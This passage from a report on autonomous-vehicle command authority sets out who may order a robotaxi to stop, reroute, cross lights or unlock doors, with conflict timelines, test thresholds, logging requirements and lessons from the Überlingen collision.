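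No order should switch off collision avoidance. The difficult case is a false obstacle, as when a car mistakes steam from a manhole for a wall while a fire engine waits behind it. An official or a remote assistant should be able to correct the mistake so that the car creeps forward, still able to brake for anything solid. If the sensors have failed completely, someone at the scene can push the car or drive it by hand, but that person has to watch for collisions.

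A new order should replace an old one only if it comes from the same person or from someone with the power to cancel the old one, and repeating an order doesn't give it more authority. A passenger who says "the front entrance, no, the side one" means the side entrance. But a Tupolev crew that always obeyed the latest instruction would have switched from descending to climbing, back to descending and then to climbing again within 35 seconds.

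Finally, every action needs one person who makes the final decision. The Tupolev's airline listed the commander in the left seat as pilot in command, but the national aviation authority's rules gave that role to the instructor in the right seat, and investigators agreed with the authority. The FAA doesn't blame the collision on this confusion, but nobody should have to settle such a question after a crash. The person who decides may also be asleep or out of reach, so every action needs a substitute decision-maker and a default. If two officers at the scene give opposite directions, the car should stay still while a remote assistant asks them to agree.

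### An authority table for an urban robotaxi

This table is for a company whose remote assistants can't steer. Bystanders have no column because they have no authority over the car, although it still has to avoid them and may stop for someone who could be an official.

"Order" means the party may start the action. "Ask" means the party may propose it, but the person with the last word must agree. "Confirm" means checking that an official's order is genuine before the car acts on it, and "veto" means preventing the action or stopping it partway.

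| Action | Passenger | Remote assistant | Fleet dispatcher | Emergency official | ADS | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change destination | Order if they booked, otherwise ask | Ask | Order if the car is empty, otherwise ask | Ask; order in an evacuation | Veto | Person who booked; dispatcher if empty; official in an evacuation |
| Pull over | Order | Order | Order | Order | Order | Official at the scene, otherwise whoever ordered it |
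| Stop now | Order | Order | Ask | Order | Order | Official at the scene, otherwise remote assistant |
| Cross a red light | No | Confirm | No | Order | Veto | Official |
| Enter a closed road | Ask | Confirm | Ask | Order | Veto | Official |
| Move after a crash | Veto | Ask | No | Order | Order or veto | Official at the scene, otherwise remote assistant |
| Unlock doors | Order, from inside | Order, from outside | No | Ask, from outside | Veto while moving | Each passenger from inside; remote assistant from outside |
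| Shut down | Ask | Order | Order if the car is empty | Order, through the remote assistant | No | Official, otherwise remote assistant |

For the two stop orders, whoever has the last word decides when the stop ends. Nobody may cancel a passenger's stop before the car has stopped, except that a passenger who ordered a pull-over may cancel it. An official may still have a stopped car moved the shortest distance that clears the way. Having the last word never allows anyone to override the ADS's veto on driving into something, or the conditions below.

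| Action | What must be true first | What the car does until then |
|---|---|---|
| Change destination | The car can reach the new place within its operational design domain and outside any closed area | Continues to the old destination |
| Pull over | A safe kerb is available | Drives to the next one |
| Stop now | The graded rule allows a stop at that point | Slows down and heads for a permitted place |
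| Cross a red light | The remote assistant has confirmed the official, and cross traffic has stopped | Waits at the line |
| Enter a closed road | The remote assistant has confirmed the official, who has given a route | Waits outside or turns round |
| Move after a crash | There is positive evidence that nobody is trapped | Stays still with its hazard lights on |
| Unlock doors | The car is stationary; from outside, there has also been a crash or the remote assistant has confirmed an official | Keeps the outside handles locked |
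| Shut down | Someone has checked the cabin and told the passengers | Stays stopped with the air conditioning on |

These conditions settle the opening case about the bump under the floor. The officer makes the final decision about moving the car, but the car stays still until somebody has looked underneath.

The table's rows don't clearly cover one common case, in which an ambulance comes up behind a robotaxi at a red light. The car may need to creep a metre or two over the line to let the ambulance pass. The table should treat this as moving aside, which the ADS may do alone if the space is clear, rather than as crossing the light, because otherwise the ambulance has to wait while someone confirms an order.

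### Passenger against remote assistant

A robotaxi has stopped behind a parked lorry on a street with a 25 mph limit.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car requests a path round the lorry |
| 6 | The remote assistant sends one that crosses into the oncoming lane |
| 7 | The ADS finds the path clear, and the car sets off |
| 9 | The passenger sees a child's feet beneath the lorry and starts to press "Stop now" |
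| 11 | The two-second press is complete, and the car brakes from 9 mph |
| 12 | The car stops, partly in the oncoming lane |
| 15 | The assistant sees an empty road and orders the car to continue, but the ADS refuses because nobody has spoken to the passenger |
| 20 | The passenger tells the assistant about the child |
| 30 | The child is back on the pavement, the assistant ends the stop, and the ADS checks the path again before the car moves |

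The table gives the right result, but the button responds too slowly. If the car accelerates at 1 m/s² during the two-second press and then brakes at 3 m/s², it travels 8.7 metres between the start of the press and the stop. If it braked as soon as the passenger touched the button, it would travel 0.7 metres. The two-second press prevents accidental stops, but here it adds eight metres, which could be the distance to the child. At low speed, the car should start braking when the press begins and drive on if the passenger lets go early.

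### Remote assistant against police officer

The second conflict is the scene from the start of the report, where two police cars block the road at night and the passenger is 200 metres from home.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car stops. Its software isn't sure that the person signalling is an officer, but it obeys and alerts the remote assistant |
| 8 | The assistant marks a path through the gap on the left |
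| 9 | The ADS finds no obstacle on the path but refuses it, because no official has ordered the car into the closed road |
| 12 | The passenger presses "Pull over", and the screen shows a kerb about 60 seconds away |
| 20 | The assistant asks over the outside speaker where the car should go, and the officer answers that it should turn round |
| 25 | The car starts to turn |
| 50 | It finishes the turn |
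| 70 | It stops at a kerb, and the passenger gets out |

A collision check alone would have let the car through the gap at 9 seconds. The car doesn't need proof of the officer's identity before it turns, because turning away on a clear road does little harm even if the officer is an impostor.

If the officer had waved the car *into* the closed road, the assistant would have had to call the police dispatch centre, and the car might have waited another two minutes. That would infuriate a real officer. Agencies could shorten the wait by telling the company about a closure when it begins, so that the assistant already knows who is there.

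### Two passengers who disagree

A couple quarrel on the way home in a car that the man booked. The woman presses "Pull over" on the shared screen, and a second later the screen shows a kerb 20 seconds away. Four seconds after her request, the man presses "Cancel".

Only the person who ordered a pull-over may cancel it, but the car can't tell who pressed the screen. If it obeyed the latest press, one passenger could keep another in the car by cancelling every request. When more than one seat is occupied and the car can't identify who cancelled, it should stop anyway. It reaches the kerb at 21 seconds and waits for 30. If the passenger who asked to stop gets out, the car leaves with the other at 51 seconds. If the stop was a mistake and both stay, they lose about half a minute.

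He can still choose the destination because he booked the ride. If she had booked it and got out, he could continue to the place she had chosen, but he would need her agreement by phone to go anywhere else.

The table handles another version of this conflict badly. Suppose one passenger presses "Stop now" while the other shouts that the men in the car behind are chasing them. On a 25 mph street the car stops, and it can't set off again until a remote assistant has spoken to the passengers. Even a ten-second wait may be too long. The alternative is to let one passenger overrule another's stop, which would help anyone who wanted to trap a companion. Trapping a companion is probably more common than a car chase, but there are no figures to confirm this.

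### A private car and a delivery robot

For a private car, the owner replaces the fleet dispatcher. The owner may set the destination from elsewhere and limit where a borrower can go, but can't cancel an occupant's stop. More importantly, the car may have no remote assistant. In that case, a support service that comes with the car or a person in the driver's seat has to confirm officials and end a "Stop now". Without either, the car waits for help to arrive.

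If the car has a steering wheel, the table needs another column for the person who can take over. In a Level 3 car, that person may be unable to do so when needed. Under J3016, a sleeping driver is still the fallback-ready user, but the California DMV defines that user as someone who can operate the vehicle and is receptive to a request to intervene, which on a plain reading excludes a sleeping driver. The table shouldn't give the driver final authority unless the car has checked that they are awake.

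Owners can't keep an old version of the table either. California's rules bar a manufacturer from letting a privately owned car drive itself on public roads until the car has the available updates. They also require the owner to accept an agreement about the system's abilities and limits before first using it. When an update changes who may give orders, owners should get a new explanation, because they may otherwise rely on the old rules in an emergency.

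A pavement delivery robot has no passengers, and stopping it has almost no downside. At 4 mph, with braking at 2 m/s², it stops in 0.8 metres. Anyone nearby should be able to stop it with a large button. But a stationary robot can block a kerb ramp that a wheelchair user needs, so anyone should also be able to push it aside. If someone presses the button while the robot is crossing a road, it should finish crossing before it stops, unless something is in its way.

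Only the recipient should be able to open the delivery robot's lid, using a code. The sender has final authority over the destination, because a thief who could redirect the robot wouldn't need to break into it. Shutting the robot down requires no cabin check, but if it is on a crossing or ramp, somebody should move it off first.

### Test cases and pass thresholds

The table has eight actions and five parties, which makes 40 possible orders, including those it forbids. Any order can follow any other, and two people in the same role can give the same order, so there are 40 × 40 = 1,600 sequences of two orders. A computer can test them all without a car. Each sequence should produce exactly one outcome, and people who didn't write the software should write down the expected outcomes before the test.

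Tests that depend on cameras, speech or traffic can't cover every case. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, then with about 95% confidence

failure rate < 3 ÷ n

So 300 tests without a failure support a claim of fewer than one failure in 100, and 3,000 support a claim of fewer than one in 1,000. This holds only if the tests resemble the situations the cars will meet, so some should come from real trips and some from people the company pays to defeat the system. The thresholds below are judgements.

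| Test | Runs | To pass |
|---|---|---|
| Every order followed by every other | 1,600 | The expected outcome every time |
| Each order with the connection cut before, during and after it | 120 | The car starts its default action every time |
| Passengers try to talk the car into a forbidden action | 3,000 | The car never carries it out |
| "Stop now" on each type of road | 1,000 per type | The car responds within half a second at least 999 times, and never takes more than two seconds |
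| Ordinary, permitted orders | 1,000 | No more than 20 refusals |

The last test detects a car that refuses too readily. Tests with remote assistants should use the worst delay as well as the average. The California DMV already requires both figures in a company's safety case.

### What to log and who should read it

For every order and refusal, the company should record:

- the original words or button press, and the structured request that reached the ADS
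- who gave the order, in what role, and how anyone checked their identity
- the times at which the car received the order, decided on it, began to act and finished
- the sensor data the ADS used and the picture on the remote assistant's screen
- the version of the table that applied, and the reason code for any refusal
- any other order in force at the time, and who ended each stop

All the times should come from synchronised clocks. After Überlingen, investigators had to build a common timeline from recorders on both aircraft, radio messages and radar tracks.

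California's required data recorder isn't enough for this purpose. It stores sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep that data for three years. The conflict at the police cars lasted 70 seconds and involved no collision, so the recorder might have saved nothing. In the Cruise crash, the car stopped and then dragged the woman 20 feet, according to the California State Assembly. A useful log must continue after the impact until someone ends the stop. Cabin audio is more sensitive, and a company could delete it after 30 days unless there was a complaint or an injury.

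Within one working day, a safety team that doesn't manage the remote assistants should review every order to cross a red light, enter a closed road or move after a crash. Each week, it should also read a random sample of the other orders, including refused ones. An outside auditor should choose a separate sample, because a company that selects its own examples can leave out the embarrassing ones.

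Regulators need the complete record. California's DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused the crash video before it showed the dragging.

The reviewers should also compare the table with the instructions other people follow. The California DMV requires a company to publish a plan telling first responders how to deal with its vehicles, and to review it at least once a year. If the table changes in March and the plan in December, then for nine months officers and cars will follow different rules, as the two crews did over Überlingen.

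### Signs that the scheme is failing

Some warning signs will appear in the logs before anyone is hurt. Passengers who press the same button three times probably don't know that the car has accepted the order. Remote assistants who resubmit a rejected path with a different label are working around the table, either because it is too strict or they are in a hurry. Police officers who stop using the voice link and stand in front of the car instead no longer trust the link. A sudden fall in refusals may be good news, or it may mean that a software update has disabled a check.

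Near misses are valuable warnings. On 31 January 2001, seventeen months before the Überlingen collision, a controller in Tokyo confused two flight numbers and ordered a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. TCAS advised the 747's crew to climb, but they followed the controller, while a nearby DC-10 descended on TCAS advice. The 747 dived under the other aircraft at the last moment, and nine people on board were seriously injured. Japanese investigators recommended to ICAO that crews always follow TCAS, but did not publish the recommendation until a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

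A robotaxi company can act much faster because it controls the software in every car. If a remote assistant's mistake nearly sends a car into a closed road full of workers, the company should that same day ban all its cars from entering closed roads, and keep the ban until it has fixed the cause and rerun the tests.
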